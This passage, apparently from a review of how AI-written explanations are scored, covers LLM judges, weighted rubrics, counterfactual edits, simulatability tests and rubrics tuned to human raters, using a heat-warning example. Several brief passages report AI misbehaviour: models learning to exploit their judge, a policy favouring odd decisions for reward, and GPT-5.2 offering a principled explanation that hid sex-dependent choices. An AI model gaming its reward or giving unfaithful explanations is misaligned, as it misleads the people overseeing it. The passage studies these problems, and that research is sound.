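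Another way to get finer scores is to use the probabilities behind the judge's reply. Before it produces a score, the model assigns a probability to each possible one. Averaging over them gives an expected score:

$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of score $k$. Suppose that for one rule the judge gives a 2 with probability 0.05, a 3 with 0.25, a 4 with 0.50 and a 5 with 0.20. The expected score is 0.10 + 0.75 + 2.00 + 1.00 = 3.85. For a second rule the probabilities are 0.10, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.10, which gives 3.55. A 4 is the most likely reply in both cases, so the plain scores would probably be the same, while the expected scores show a preference for the first rule.

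The same idea works for yes/no questions, where the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This might have made RBRL's compatibility question more useful, since the answer was "yes" at every step. The score would have helped if the probability of "yes" varied between rules, say from 0.60 to 0.99, but not if it was 0.99 for all of them.

Expected scores are calculated from probabilities that some providers don't reveal. Gu and colleagues also caution that the method depends heavily on the exact prompt and on how the model splits text into tokens, the word fragments it works with. A 0.95 probability that the model will produce the word "yes" doesn't mean that the rule has a 95% chance of meeting the criterion.

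### Adding up weighted criteria

Some criteria matter more than others, so many developers give each one a weight. In the version that Bhattarai and colleagues use, the judge awards each criterion between zero and its full weight, and the reward is the share of available points:

$$r=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_j,\qquad W=\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j$$

where $M$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$ and $s_j$ the points awarded for it. The table applies this to two of the heat rules, with invented criteria and scores.

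| Criterion | Weight | "Warn when the heat index is above 105 °F and at least three warnings remain" | "Weigh the danger of the heat against the warnings that remain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a clear threshold | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Covers days when few warnings remain | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Applies to today's conditions | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Is easy to remember | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Reward | | 0.80 | 0.30 |

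The rewards differ by 0.50, of which the threshold accounts for 0.40 and today's conditions for 0.10. A single overall score wouldn't provide this breakdown, though the breakdown helps the developer more than the policy because the training algorithm receives only the total. The gap also depends on the chosen weights. If all four criteria counted equally, the rewards would be 0.83 and 0.46, and the gap would shrink to 0.375.

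Partial credit makes early training more efficient. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. Suppose a model gets a question completely right only 2% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for anything else. The chance that all 32 answers in a group fail is 0.98³², or about 52%, so more than half of such groups would be wasted. If answers were scored on several criteria instead, some of those failed answers would earn more than others, and the model could learn from the difference.

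Using several criteria can also reduce random error. If the judge's errors on the criteria are independent, and each has variance $\tau^2$ when scores run from 0 to 1, the variance of the reward is

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\tau^2\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\frac{w_j}{W}\right)^2$$

When weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are scaled to add up to 1, their squares sum to 0.30, so the typical error falls to about 55% of what it would be for one criterion. With equal weights it would fall to 50%. These figures assume independent errors, which is generous because one model scores all the criteria, and if it misreads a rule it may get several of them wrong in the same direction. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this kind don't average out.

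### Where the criteria come from

Work on judge rewards that people can read predates RBRL. In 2024, Shen, John and Fain posted *Explainable Rewards in RLHF Using LLM-as-a-Judge* on OpenReview, a peer-review site. Tec and colleagues cite it for the general practice of using a judge, not for any particular result.

Tec and colleagues wrote their three questions themselves, which is manageable for one narrow task. Writing good criteria for a general-purpose chatbot takes a lot of expert work. Recent projects have tried to produce criteria automatically from people's preferences or documents.

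*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) starts from pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. A language model explains step by step why the better answer won, turns each explanation into short general statements, and merges the duplicates, which typically leaves 1–2% of the original list. Wang and Xiong call these statements rules, but they function as criteria, because a judge checks each one against a new answer and replies yes or no. The reward is the share of yeses plus the score of an ordinary reward model. Unlike RBRL, *AUTORULE* rescales the judge's part so that the two are of similar size.

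They extracted one set of criteria from only 256 examples and used it to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length, the trained model won 21.6% of the time. The best comparison model, trained with the same reward model but without the criteria, won 16.8%, so the relative gain was 28.6%. With a second set of criteria, drawn from human preferences on half of the MT-Bench questions, scores for follow-up questions in the other half rose from 7.38 to 7.83 out of 10, while scores for opening questions fell from 7.98 to 7.88.

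The criteria may not account for all of the gain. Wang and Xiong also told the judge to answer yes only if a response was concise and met the criterion, so every question rewarded brevity. That instruction may explain part of the gain on a benchmark that corrects for length. The results also come from judges, not people, but these were GPT-4 models rather than the small Llama model used in training, so the gain can't simply reflect the quirks of one judge. The preference labels behind the first set of criteria came from a language model, so for that set the preferences, criteria and scores were all machine-generated. Wang and Xiong found that criteria drawn from human labels matched their source preferences better.

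At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, took the opposite route and started from a finished reward model. Their method, ARGO, searches for a written rubric that makes a judge choose as the reward model does. A language model proposes rubrics, a judge applies each one to pairs of answers, and rubrics that bring the judge closer to the reward model earn a higher reward. The language model also receives feedback on its earlier attempts. The aim is to minimise

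$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{RM}},\,p_{\text{judge}}\right)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{RM}}$ and $p_{\text{judge}}$ are the probabilities that the reward model and the judge assign to the first answer being better. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are. If the reward model gives the first answer a probability of 0.8 and the judge gives it 0.6, the divergence is about 0.09. If the judge gives it 0.2, and so prefers the wrong answer, the divergence is about 0.83. Mild disagreement costs little, while a reversed preference costs a lot.

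On preferences from ordinary users, the resulting rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Rubrics trained directly on the users' choices reached about 64%, probably because individual choices are noisier than a reward model's predictions. The higher figure is encouraging, but it measures agreement with the reward model rather than with people, and a rubric that matches the reward model closely also copies its mistakes.

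ARGO is useful because it exposes such mistakes. The rubric for ordinary users gave high weight to concrete output, "even if minor inaccuracies", and favoured answers that accept the user's premise. The rubric for experts who knew OpenAI's policies well gave more weight to accuracy and to following instructions. In a separate test on web pages, the reward model gave a higher score to a more attractive page with broken buttons. A developer who relied on the reward model alone might not discover these preferences until a trained system had acquired them.

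Bhattarai and colleagues draw their criteria from documents, starting with roughly 100,000 scientific and technical texts. A language model wrote questions about these texts, each with a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. The model being trained receives only the question, while the judge also receives the relevant passage. The judge can therefore catch a false claim that would sound convincing to someone without the source.

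The trained model, another small Llama, scored 71.7% on new questions, compared with 26.1% before training and 41.8% after conventional training on example answers. The same judge provided both the training reward and these scores, so they mainly show that the model learned what this judge rewards. Tests with fixed answers are better evidence. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, accuracy rose from 25.2%, about the level of guessing, to 33.9%. Gains on two mathematics benchmarks were smaller, at 2.8 and 0.9 percentage points.

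These results come from a single training run. Bhattarai and colleagues didn't run the outside tests on the conventionally trained model or compare the rubric with a single overall score from the same judge. Training against a judge seems to have improved the model's scientific answers, but it is unknown how much the separate criteria contributed.

The hidden passage suggests a way to fix a weakness in RBRL, whose judge has to decide whether a rule points to the best action without being told the best action. In a simulation built on past summers, a developer could show the judge the following weeks' weather but keep it from the policy. The judge could then give a lower score to a rule that is clear but would waste warnings before a severe heatwave. The developer would need to instruct the judge to allow for bad luck, since an unexpected heatwave can make a sensible rule look bad.

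### A readable rubric can still be misapplied

An explicit rubric lets anyone read what a system is supposed to be rewarded for, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will award points accordingly. For example, a judge might be asked "Does the rule give a clear threshold?" about the rule "Warn when the heat is well above normal for the season." It might wrongly award the point because the rule compares today's heat with something, even though an official who needs a number would say the threshold isn't clear.

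Wang and Xiong tested how stable such answers are by asking their judge the same questions 100 times. On average, about 83% of its replies agreed with the majority answer. They consider this highly consistent, though the lowest possible figure is 50%, because one of two answers must have at least half the replies. Averaging over many criteria would reduce the noise from inconsistent replies, but it wouldn't help if the majority answer was wrong. The test wouldn't detect that error either, because a judge that misunderstood a criterion in the same way every time would score 100%.

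ARGO offers evidence that a rubric's wording affects how well a judge applies it. Some early rubrics contained overrides, such as a cap on the total score if an answer broke a particular requirement. Sodhi and colleagues describe these as "easy to misapply". Later rubrics were simpler and mostly dropped the overrides, and the judge's accuracy improved, although both kinds of rubric were readable. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether deleting an unwanted preference from a rubric would remove it from a system trained on the edited version.

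Bhattarai and colleagues also acknowledge that they had not yet measured their judge's agreement with people or with other judges. They note that a model could score well on new questions and still have learned to exploit that judge.

The best reply to the objection is that explicit criteria make a judge's errors easier to find. If a judge gives a rule 6 out of 10 and a person gives it 8, a developer can't tell from the scores what they disagree about. If they both answer the same three questions instead, the developer can see which criterion they disagree on and reword it. A person would need two and a half hours to answer RBRL's questions for 100 rules, a twentieth of the time the judge saves in one run.

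## The case for testing explanations by prediction and intervention

Separate criteria help a developer see where a judge and a person disagree, but the two can also agree and be wrong. They would probably both approve the explanation that attributed a warning to the heat when the policy had issued it because the day was Friday. Running the system on an equally hot Tuesday would expose the mistake.

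Supporters of the second position want the score to come from this kind of check. They rate an explanation by what it lets someone predict about the system or change in it, because a judge that only reads the explanation can assess whether it is plausible but not whether it is faithful to the system.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) shows that an explanation can be coherent and factually correct but still mislead readers about the model's other answers. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't.

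The researchers also measured the correlation between an explanation's plausibility and its precision, the share of related questions on which the model answered as a reader of the explanation would expect. People rated the plausibility of four explanations for each question. The correlation was only 0.01. Inconsistent rating can't account for a figure that low, because different raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.39. An LLM judge that reproduced these ratings perfectly would be just as bad at picking the explanation that best predicts the model's answers.

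### Changing the input until the decision flips

The most direct way to find out what drives a decision is to change the input and run the system again. In *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (2023), Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues had language models make the changes. They wanted to explain the decisions of DistilBERT, a small language model that they had trained further to sort texts into categories. Tec and colleagues cite this work in support of their judge.

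They used 250 texts from each of three datasets, all of which DistilBERT had labelled correctly. IMDB contains film reviews, which are positive or negative. AG News contains short news articles on four topics. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each text, the language model received three prompts in turn:

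1. Latent features: given the text and the classifier's label, list the higher-level features that caused the label, such as tone or ambiguity.
2. Associated words: list the words in the text that go with those features.
3. Minimal edit: change as few of those words as possible so that the label changes, and keep the text plausible.

For an invented review that reads "A dull plot and wooden acting", the features might be "negative tone" and "criticism", and the words "dull" and "wooden". The edited review could be "A gripping plot and superb acting". This is a counterfactual explanation, and DistilBERT then labels it. The label flip score is the percentage of edited texts that receive a new label:

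$$\text{LFS}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x'_i)\neq f(x_i)\right]$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's label for text $i$, $x'_i$ is the edited version, and the bracket counts 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they don't.

The test runs this particular classifier on the edited text and records the label, which takes almost no compute and requires no judge. A judge could only predict the label, and it might approve an edit that ought to change the label but doesn't.

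| Language model | IMDB | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 97.2% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.42% | 36.71% | 34.14% |
| GPT-4 | 98.0% | 84.8% | 70.4% |

All three are early OpenAI models that are long out of date, but their scores show a trade-off that still matters between flipping labels and staying close to the original text. Changing a label on AG News can mean turning an article about sport into one about business, which takes more than a small edit. GPT-4 flipped more than twice as many labels there as the other two models, but its edited texts were much less similar in meaning to the originals, scoring 0.63 compared with about 0.88.

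An ablation on IMDB tested whether the first two prompts helped. Without the latent features, GPT-3.5's score fell from 86.42% to 78.52%, and without either step it fell to 59.19%. The same changes made little difference for text-davinci-003 (97.2% to 95.39%). The two steps helped one model write edits that flip labels, but this doesn't show that DistilBERT's predictions depended on the listed features.

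A flip is limited evidence about the original decision. The third prompt allowed the edit to change the text's meaning, and the gripping plot and superb acting make the review positive, so any competent classifier would change its label, whatever had produced the first one. The edit also changed two words, so the flip doesn't show whether DistilBERT had relied on "dull", "wooden" or both.

The same thing could happen with the heat system. Suppose a language model explains a Friday warning by the heat, then tests this with an edited day that has a heat index of 85 °F but is also a Monday. The system doesn't warn, and the change is wrongly attributed to the heat. Two more runs, each with only one of the changes, would reveal the mistake. But single changes can mislead too. If the policy warned on every hot day and every Friday, neither change alone would stop the warning on a hot Friday, and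 a developer might conclude that neither heat nor day mattered. The developer would need to test all four combinations of heat and day to see how both affect the warning.

A further problem with editing text is that a language model tends to change more than it should. Asked to remove a boast, it might also tidy the grammar. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) found that such side effects can seriously bias the results. To reduce this bias, the researchers have the model remove the boast and then put it back, and they compare those two versions with each other. Both versions have been rewritten, so the effect of the tidier grammar largely cancels out.

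### Predicting decisions from an explanation

In the other kind of test, researchers make the edits and a reader predicts what the system will do. Simulatability is how well someone can predict a system's decisions from its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Kim and colleagues, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) cites Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 work on how to evaluate interpretable machine learning. The early studies used human readers. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested which kinds of explanation helped users predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Language models have since replaced human readers in much of this work.

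It matters which decision the reader has to predict. If it is the decision that the explanation is about, the text can simply give it away, as in "I issued a warning because the heat is dangerous". Chen and colleagues therefore ask about other, related inputs. They define precision as

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\left[h(x')=o(x')\right]$$

where $C^*$ is the set of related inputs for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ is the answer that the reader infers and $o(x')$ is the system's actual answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 80% on yes/no questions, where guessing would give 50%. To check that the test can detect bad explanations, the researchers made a model defend answers that it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

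An explanation can have high precision without being any use, if the reader would have predicted the answers anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had readers predict each decision both with and without the explanation, and calculated

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

This normalised simulatability gain is the share of the reader's errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The study tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details, with five other models as readers. The gain was between 11% and 37%. Models' explanations of their own decisions helped readers more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, even when the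 other models were stronger.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five readers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the four men. The principle in the first explanation was clear and respectable, so no one could have found this fault by reading that explanation alone.

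The choice of reader can undermine the test, because a model may ignore the explanation and solve the task itself, as Poché and colleagues found. They tested readers on classifiers' decisions, half of which were wrong, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Some readers scored over 70% when told only the names of the categories. They must have matched the classifier on at least 40% of its mistakes, perhaps because the same texts are hard for both. Adding explanations changed their predictions very little.

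Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class 1" forces the reader to use the explanation, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which name belongs to which label. Poché and colleagues wrote dummy explanations that did only this, with nothing about how the classifier works, and the dummies beat every real method. The researchers recommend including such a dummy in every test, using several readers, and testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

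### Using predictions as a training reward

The score from a prediction test can also serve as a reward in training. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained language models to write out reasoning from which a second model could predict their answers to altered questions. Reasoning counted as helpful if it turned a wrong prediction into a right one, and as harmful if it did the reverse. For their more varied questions, they kept only those on which the two models disagreed about the correct answer. If the second model solved such a question itself instead of using the reasoning, its prediction would be wrong, which closes the loophole that Poché and colleagues describe.

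The results depended heavily on the kind of alteration. In one set of tests, the researchers planted a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and readers had to tell whether it had influenced the answer. Training improved the readers' performance on these tests by 35 points, but it improved accuracy on the more varied questions by only 2 points. A model can learn to report one familiar kind of influence without becoming much more predictable in general.

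Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained a language model to explain decisions that it never sees. It receives only the situation and writes its reasoning. Other language models read the situation and the reasoning, and assign a probability to each possible decision. Each sentence then earns a reward equal to the change it makes in the probability of the actual decision:

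$$r_k=p(a\mid c,s_{1:k})-p(a\mid c,s_{1:k-1})$$

where $a$ is the actual decision, $c$ the situation and $s_{1:k}$ the first $k$ sentences. Suppose the probability is 0.30 before the first sentence and then 0.35, 0.75 and 0.72. The three sentences earn 0.05, 0.40 and −0.03, and the total of 0.42 is the difference between the last probability and the first. The sum therefore measures how much the explanation helped the reader, much as Mayne and colleagues do. A further reward of 1 goes to explanations from which the reader gets the decision right.

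Hiding the decision from the explainer matters because it could otherwise earn the full reward by stating the decision. The explainer could still guess the decision and state it, so Yang and colleagues also tested explanations with every explicit mention of the decision masked. Accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, which means readers were mostly using the reasoning.

The probabilities that the explainer trains on don't come straight from the readers, whose predictions Yang and colleagues considered too noisy. They come from a flow-matching model, which starts from random numbers and moves them in small steps until they form a plausible set of reader's probabilities. It learns by minimising

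$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert(z_1-z_0)-\varphi(t,z_t\mid c,y)\right\rVert^2\right],\qquad z_t=t\,z_1+(1-t)\,z_0$$

$z_0$ is the random start, $z_1$ is the set of probabilities that a real reader gave after reading explanation $y$, and $z_t$ is a point on the straight line between them. The function $\varphi$ learns the direction of travel at each point. Different random starts lead to different probabilities, much as different people draw different conclusions from the same text. The average of these probabilities is the reward.

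Yang and colleagues present a proof that flow matching brings the reward close to what human readers would give, provided the model readers' errors follow a known pattern. The proof has a gap because one step treats the distance between model readers and people as zero, although the paper's own comparison case gives a positive value for the same distance. When that distance is included, the guarantee is no better than the one for a method without flow matching, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

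The results are encouraging. GPT-4o inferred 76.4% of a trained policy's decisions in the strategy game StarCraft II from the explanations, compared with 64.0% when the explainer had trained directly on the model readers' probabilities. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 77.2% on professional exam questions and from 69.4% to 80.4% on mathematics problems. In a test with 45 people on the mathematics problems, readers chose the right answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% and 63.5% with explanations from two other training methods.

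The StarCraft result is the most relevant to RBRL because the explainer had to infer a separate policy's choices. For the exam and mathematics questions, the "decision" was the correct answer, so an explainer could score better by getting better at answering the questions. The human test has the same weakness. Also, since the explainer never sees the policy's workings or even its decision, it may reach the right action through reasoning the policy didn't use.

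### When interventions and a judge score the same explanations

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of score, so the two can be compared. It aims to explain the scores that reward models give. Its explainer reads a question and two answers, then proposes features that might have earned one answer the higher score, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

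Two interventions test each proposal. A language model adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its reward. The reward model then scores the edited answers. Proposals that pass both tests become the preferred examples for further training, and an equal number of failed proposals become the examples to avoid.

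One illustration uses the question "Why can cattle fly?" Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct statement to the end of a good answer lowered its reward from 7.06 to 5.75. The second edit is a fairly clean test of directness. The first also made the answer more accurate, which may explain part of the increase.

A judge, GPT-5-mini, separately scored the proposals from 0 to 2. It read both answers but not their rewards, and assessed whether the proposed features distinguish the answers and have the right scope and direction. The table shows the results for one of the three reward models.

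| Explainer | Passed both interventions | Judge's score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Older method with a fixed list of features | 21.1% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 1.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training on interventions | 32.3% | 1.33 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on interventions | 48.4% | 1.65 |

The two scores broadly agree. He and colleagues tested eight explainers on each reward model, and the rankings by the two scores had rank correlations of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.99. The judge's score also rose after training on the interventions, although it wasn't part of the reward. Some of that rise may come from a filter, because a language model had already discarded proposals that didn't distinguish the two answers, and distinguishing them is one of the judge's criteria.

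The explanations look better by the judge's scores than by the intervention tests. The judge gave the trained explainer 1.65 out of 2, but only 48.4% of its proposals passed both interventions. If each intervention succeeded by chance half the time, 25% of proposals would pass both, so 48.4% is a real but modest achievement. The chance rate could be higher, because almost any edit might improve a poor answer or spoil a good one. Scoring random edits with the same reward model would measure that rate.

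These correlations don't necessarily contradict the 0.01 that Chen and colleagues found, because the two studies compare different things. He and colleagues' figures are averages for whole explainers, and a better explainer may well write texts that both read better and predict better. Chen and colleagues compared explanations of the same answer. A training reward usually has to make that kind of comparison, as when RBRL's policy chooses among five rules for one day. He and colleagues don't report how well the scores agree on individual explanations, so their results can't show that the judge could replace the interventions in training. Their judge was also given both answers, which is more information than most judges of explanations get.

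The explanations also helped change the reward models. He and colleagues looked for features that seemed to earn reward without improving an answer, such as padding, and trained the models not to favour them. On a benchmark of such weaknesses, this raised the score of the reward model in the table from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% for the same amount of ordinary training data.

### A hidden-action test for heat rules

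A hidden-action test could replace RBRL's prediction question. A second language model, different from the one that writes the rules and chooses the actions, receives the rule and the day's conditions and predicts whether the system will warn. The reward is the probability that this reader gives to the action the system took:

$$m_t=\hat p(a_t\mid s_t,u_t),\qquad r^{\text{rule}}_t=\frac{m_t+q_{2,t}+q_{3,t}}{3}$$

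where $a_t$ is the hidden action, $s_t$ the day's conditions and $u_t$ the rule. The other two questions stay as they are. A separate model is preferable because a reader with the same weights as the decision-maker might predict its choices from shared habits that an official doesn't have.

The table uses the day with a heat index of 107 °F and four warnings left. The probabilities are invented.

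| Rule | Hidden action | Reader's probability with the rule | Without the rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn above 105 °F if at least three warnings remain | warn | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Hold back unless the heat index is above 110 °F | don't warn | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Weigh the danger of the heat against the warnings that remain | warn | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Warn on a dangerous day unless a worse one seems likely this week | warn | 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.15 |

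If the developer counted only whether the reader's best guess was right, all four rules would get full marks. The third rule is almost empty, but most readers would expect a warning at 107 °F without it. Using the reader's probabilities separates the rules better, though 0.87 is still high for a rule that adds so little.

Subtracting the reader's probability without the rule would correct this, but it would be a mistake to train on the resulting gain, which is better suited to reporting results. The 110 °F rule has by far the largest gain because it leads to a decision that nobody expects. When researchers evaluate explanations, the decision is already fixed, so the subtraction is fair. In RBRL, the policy's choice of rule influences the decision, so the policy could get a higher reward by choosing rules that lead to strange decisions, such as staying silent in dangerous heat.

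A safer correction is to test each rule on several days. The developer could store ten sets of conditions, including borderline ones, and have both the decision-maker and the reader apply the rule to each. The vague rule would do badly on a 98 °F day with two warnings left, when the reader has little else to base a prediction on. Testing on several days would also catch a "rule" such as "Issue a warning today", which predicts today's action perfectly but doesn't help the reader predict actions on other days.

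Testing a rule on one day costs nothing extra, because the prediction replaces a question to the judge. Testing it on ten more days adds 20 requests per rule, or 40,000 over a run of 2,000 steps. RBRL already makes about six requests per step, and a run costs at most $10. At the same price per request, the extra requests would cost about $33.

The decision-maker may also choose differently when it receives the same rule and conditions twice. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cautions against treating a single run as proof that an explanation is faithful or unfaithful. If the decision-maker warns in 70% of repeated runs, even the best possible reader will guess right only 70% of the time. Running each decision several times would show how much of the error comes from the rule and how much from the decision-maker's inconsistency.

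A correct prediction still doesn't prove that the rule caused the action, since the language model could have decided from the conditions alone. The developer can test this with an intervention, keeping the day's conditions the same and replacing the 105 °F rule with the 110 °F one. At 107 °F, the system should then stop warning. If it warns under both rules, the rule, however clear, had no effect on that day's decision.

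### Replies to the case for testing

These tests require access to the decision-maker. In RBRL, the developer has that access and can run the system on any invented day. But if a hospital's system refuses a patient a monitor, the patient usually can't rerun the system with a different pulse. Someone who does have access may not need the explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Would this change your answer?* that anyone with access to a model could run the altered input instead of predicting the result.

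Their own work suggests why explanations remain useful. They built an automated investigator that finds odd behaviour in language models and tests possible causes. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Few people would have thought to run that test unless something had suggested that the names caused the error.

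Each investigation costs $1 to $2, mainly because it involves 5 to 15 experiments with repeated runs. At that price, investigating every rule in a 2,000-step RBRL run would cost $2,000 to $4,000. Checking a cause that an explanation already names would be cheaper than searching for one. Karvonen and colleagues also found that cheaper models could do the work for less than a tenth of the price. Even so, a judge that reads the text once will usually be cheaper than a thorough set of interventions.

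A text can also predict well but be unreadable. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model's raw weights, which are perfectly faithful because they produce every decision, but no person can interpret them. A less extreme risk is that a model reading the text can follow tangled wording that an official couldn't. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that more fluent rewrites of an explanation don't necessarily make a model easier to predict, so rewarding polish isn't the solution. A developer would need to score readability separately, which a judge can do from the text alone.

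Finally, an explanation can accurately predict a system's behaviour even when that behaviour is bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which describes a way to train models to behave as their explanations suggest, gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The policy is poor, but an accurate explanation of it would let people foresee when the model will refuse too much or too little. Hase and Potts likewise accept that a model trained with their method may keep deferring to a supposed professor, as long as it admits doing so. A rule to warn whenever the heat index is above 90 °F would pass the hidden-action test nearly every day, even if it wasted many warnings. RBRL's environment reward can penalise wasted warnings, but a developer who trained only the explanations would not have that penalty.

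## The case for keeping human ratings as the standard

An explanation that lets a language model predict a system's decisions may still baffle the officials, doctors and patients who need it. Supporters of the third position therefore define success by human assessment. They accept that a language model judge can do most of the scoring, provided its developers have first fitted it to human ratings and people keep checking it against new ones.

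### What an explanation is for

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other. Miller describes an explanation as a transfer of knowledge, shaped by what the explainer thinks the listener already believes. People rarely expect to hear more than one or two causes of an event, and they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else.

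Suppose a health office issues a heat warning on Monday but not on Tuesday, though the heat index is 104 °F on both days. The mayor asks why there was no warning on Tuesday. The answer "The heat index was below 105 °F" is true and clear, but it doesn't help the mayor, who wants to know what changed, because the index was below 105 °F on Monday too. A judge that reads only Tuesday's conditions and the answer would probably approve it.

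Other researchers describe the purpose of explanations differently, but they also judge success by the effect on the reader. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (2026) starts from research suggesting that the main function of human explanations is to foster learning. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), explanations give users a justification that helps them decide how far to trust an output and lets them contest it. A score for the text is only a surrogate for whether the reader has learned something or can now challenge a decision. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) favours evaluating explanations against users' own goals and expectations rather than relying solely on surrogate metrics or expert judgment.

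Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal, which succeeds only if someone receives and understands it. They searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 253 mentioned human testing in the title or abstract, and only 128 (0.7%) included a test of the method on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a common term for such a test. An earlier survey that they cite found tests with users in about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences.

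### Fitting a judge to people's reasons

Netflix explains some recommendations by comparing a title with something the viewer has already watched. During tests, its system wrote hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week, far too many for people to check. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) fitted judges to human ratings with a method called Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning, which they describe in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*.

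They began with about 900 explanations that raters had passed or failed, in roughly equal numbers. Raters gave a written reason for every failure. Some of the explanations came from the system itself, but writing experts also composed ones with known faults, and a language model produced borderline cases. Each explanation must meet three criteria, which Netflix keeps confidential, and each criterion has its own judge and rubric. Tuning changes the wording of the rubric and leaves the model's weights alone:

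1. The judge applies the current rubric to each explanation and returns a pass or a fail, with a reason.
2. A second model looks at the explanations that both judge and rater failed, and decides whether they gave the same reason.
3. Another model receives the explanations on which the verdicts differed and those that failed for different reasons, and rewrites the rubric.
4. The loop repeats with the new rubric. The developers keep the version that does best on a separate set of rated explanations.

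The second step matters because a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a rater fails the heat rule "Warn when it is dangerously hot" because it names no threshold, and the judge fails it because it is short. Their verdicts match, but this judge would also fail "Warn above 105 °F", which is clear but even shorter.

To choose between rubrics, Kong and colleagues combine three measures:

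$$s=3\,\text{Spec}+\text{Rec}+\text{RA}$$

Spec is the share of bad explanations that the judge fails, Rec is the share of good ones that it passes, and RA is the share of bad ones that it fails for the rater's reason. Suppose raters failed 100 explanations and passed 100. With one rubric, the judge fails 80 of the bad ones, 60 of them for the rater's reason, and passes 90 of the good ones. The rubric's score is 3(0.8) + 0.9 + 0.6 = 3.9. With a stricter rubric, the judge fails 85 of the bad ones, again 60 for the rater's reason, but passes only 80 of the good ones. The stricter rubric scores higher, at 3(0.85) + 0.8 + 0.6 = 3.95, even though the judge makes 35 mistakes with it instead of 30.

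This weighting suits Netflix because viewers see any bad explanation that the judge passes, while a good one that it fails goes back for rewriting. A developer using the judge for a training reward might prefer equal weights, because the policy also learns the wrong thing when the judge fails a clear rule.

Kong and colleagues compared their method with an otherwise identical loop that used only the differing verdicts. They ran both eight times, reshuffling the examples each time. For one criterion, the original rubric was already so good that neither method could improve it much. For another, comparing reasons helped the judge catch more bad explanations but also made it reject more good ones. For the last criterion, comparing reasons improved on the original rubric. Every rewrite based on verdicts alone made the judge much worse at catching bad explanations, so with that method the developers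 would have kept the original rubric.

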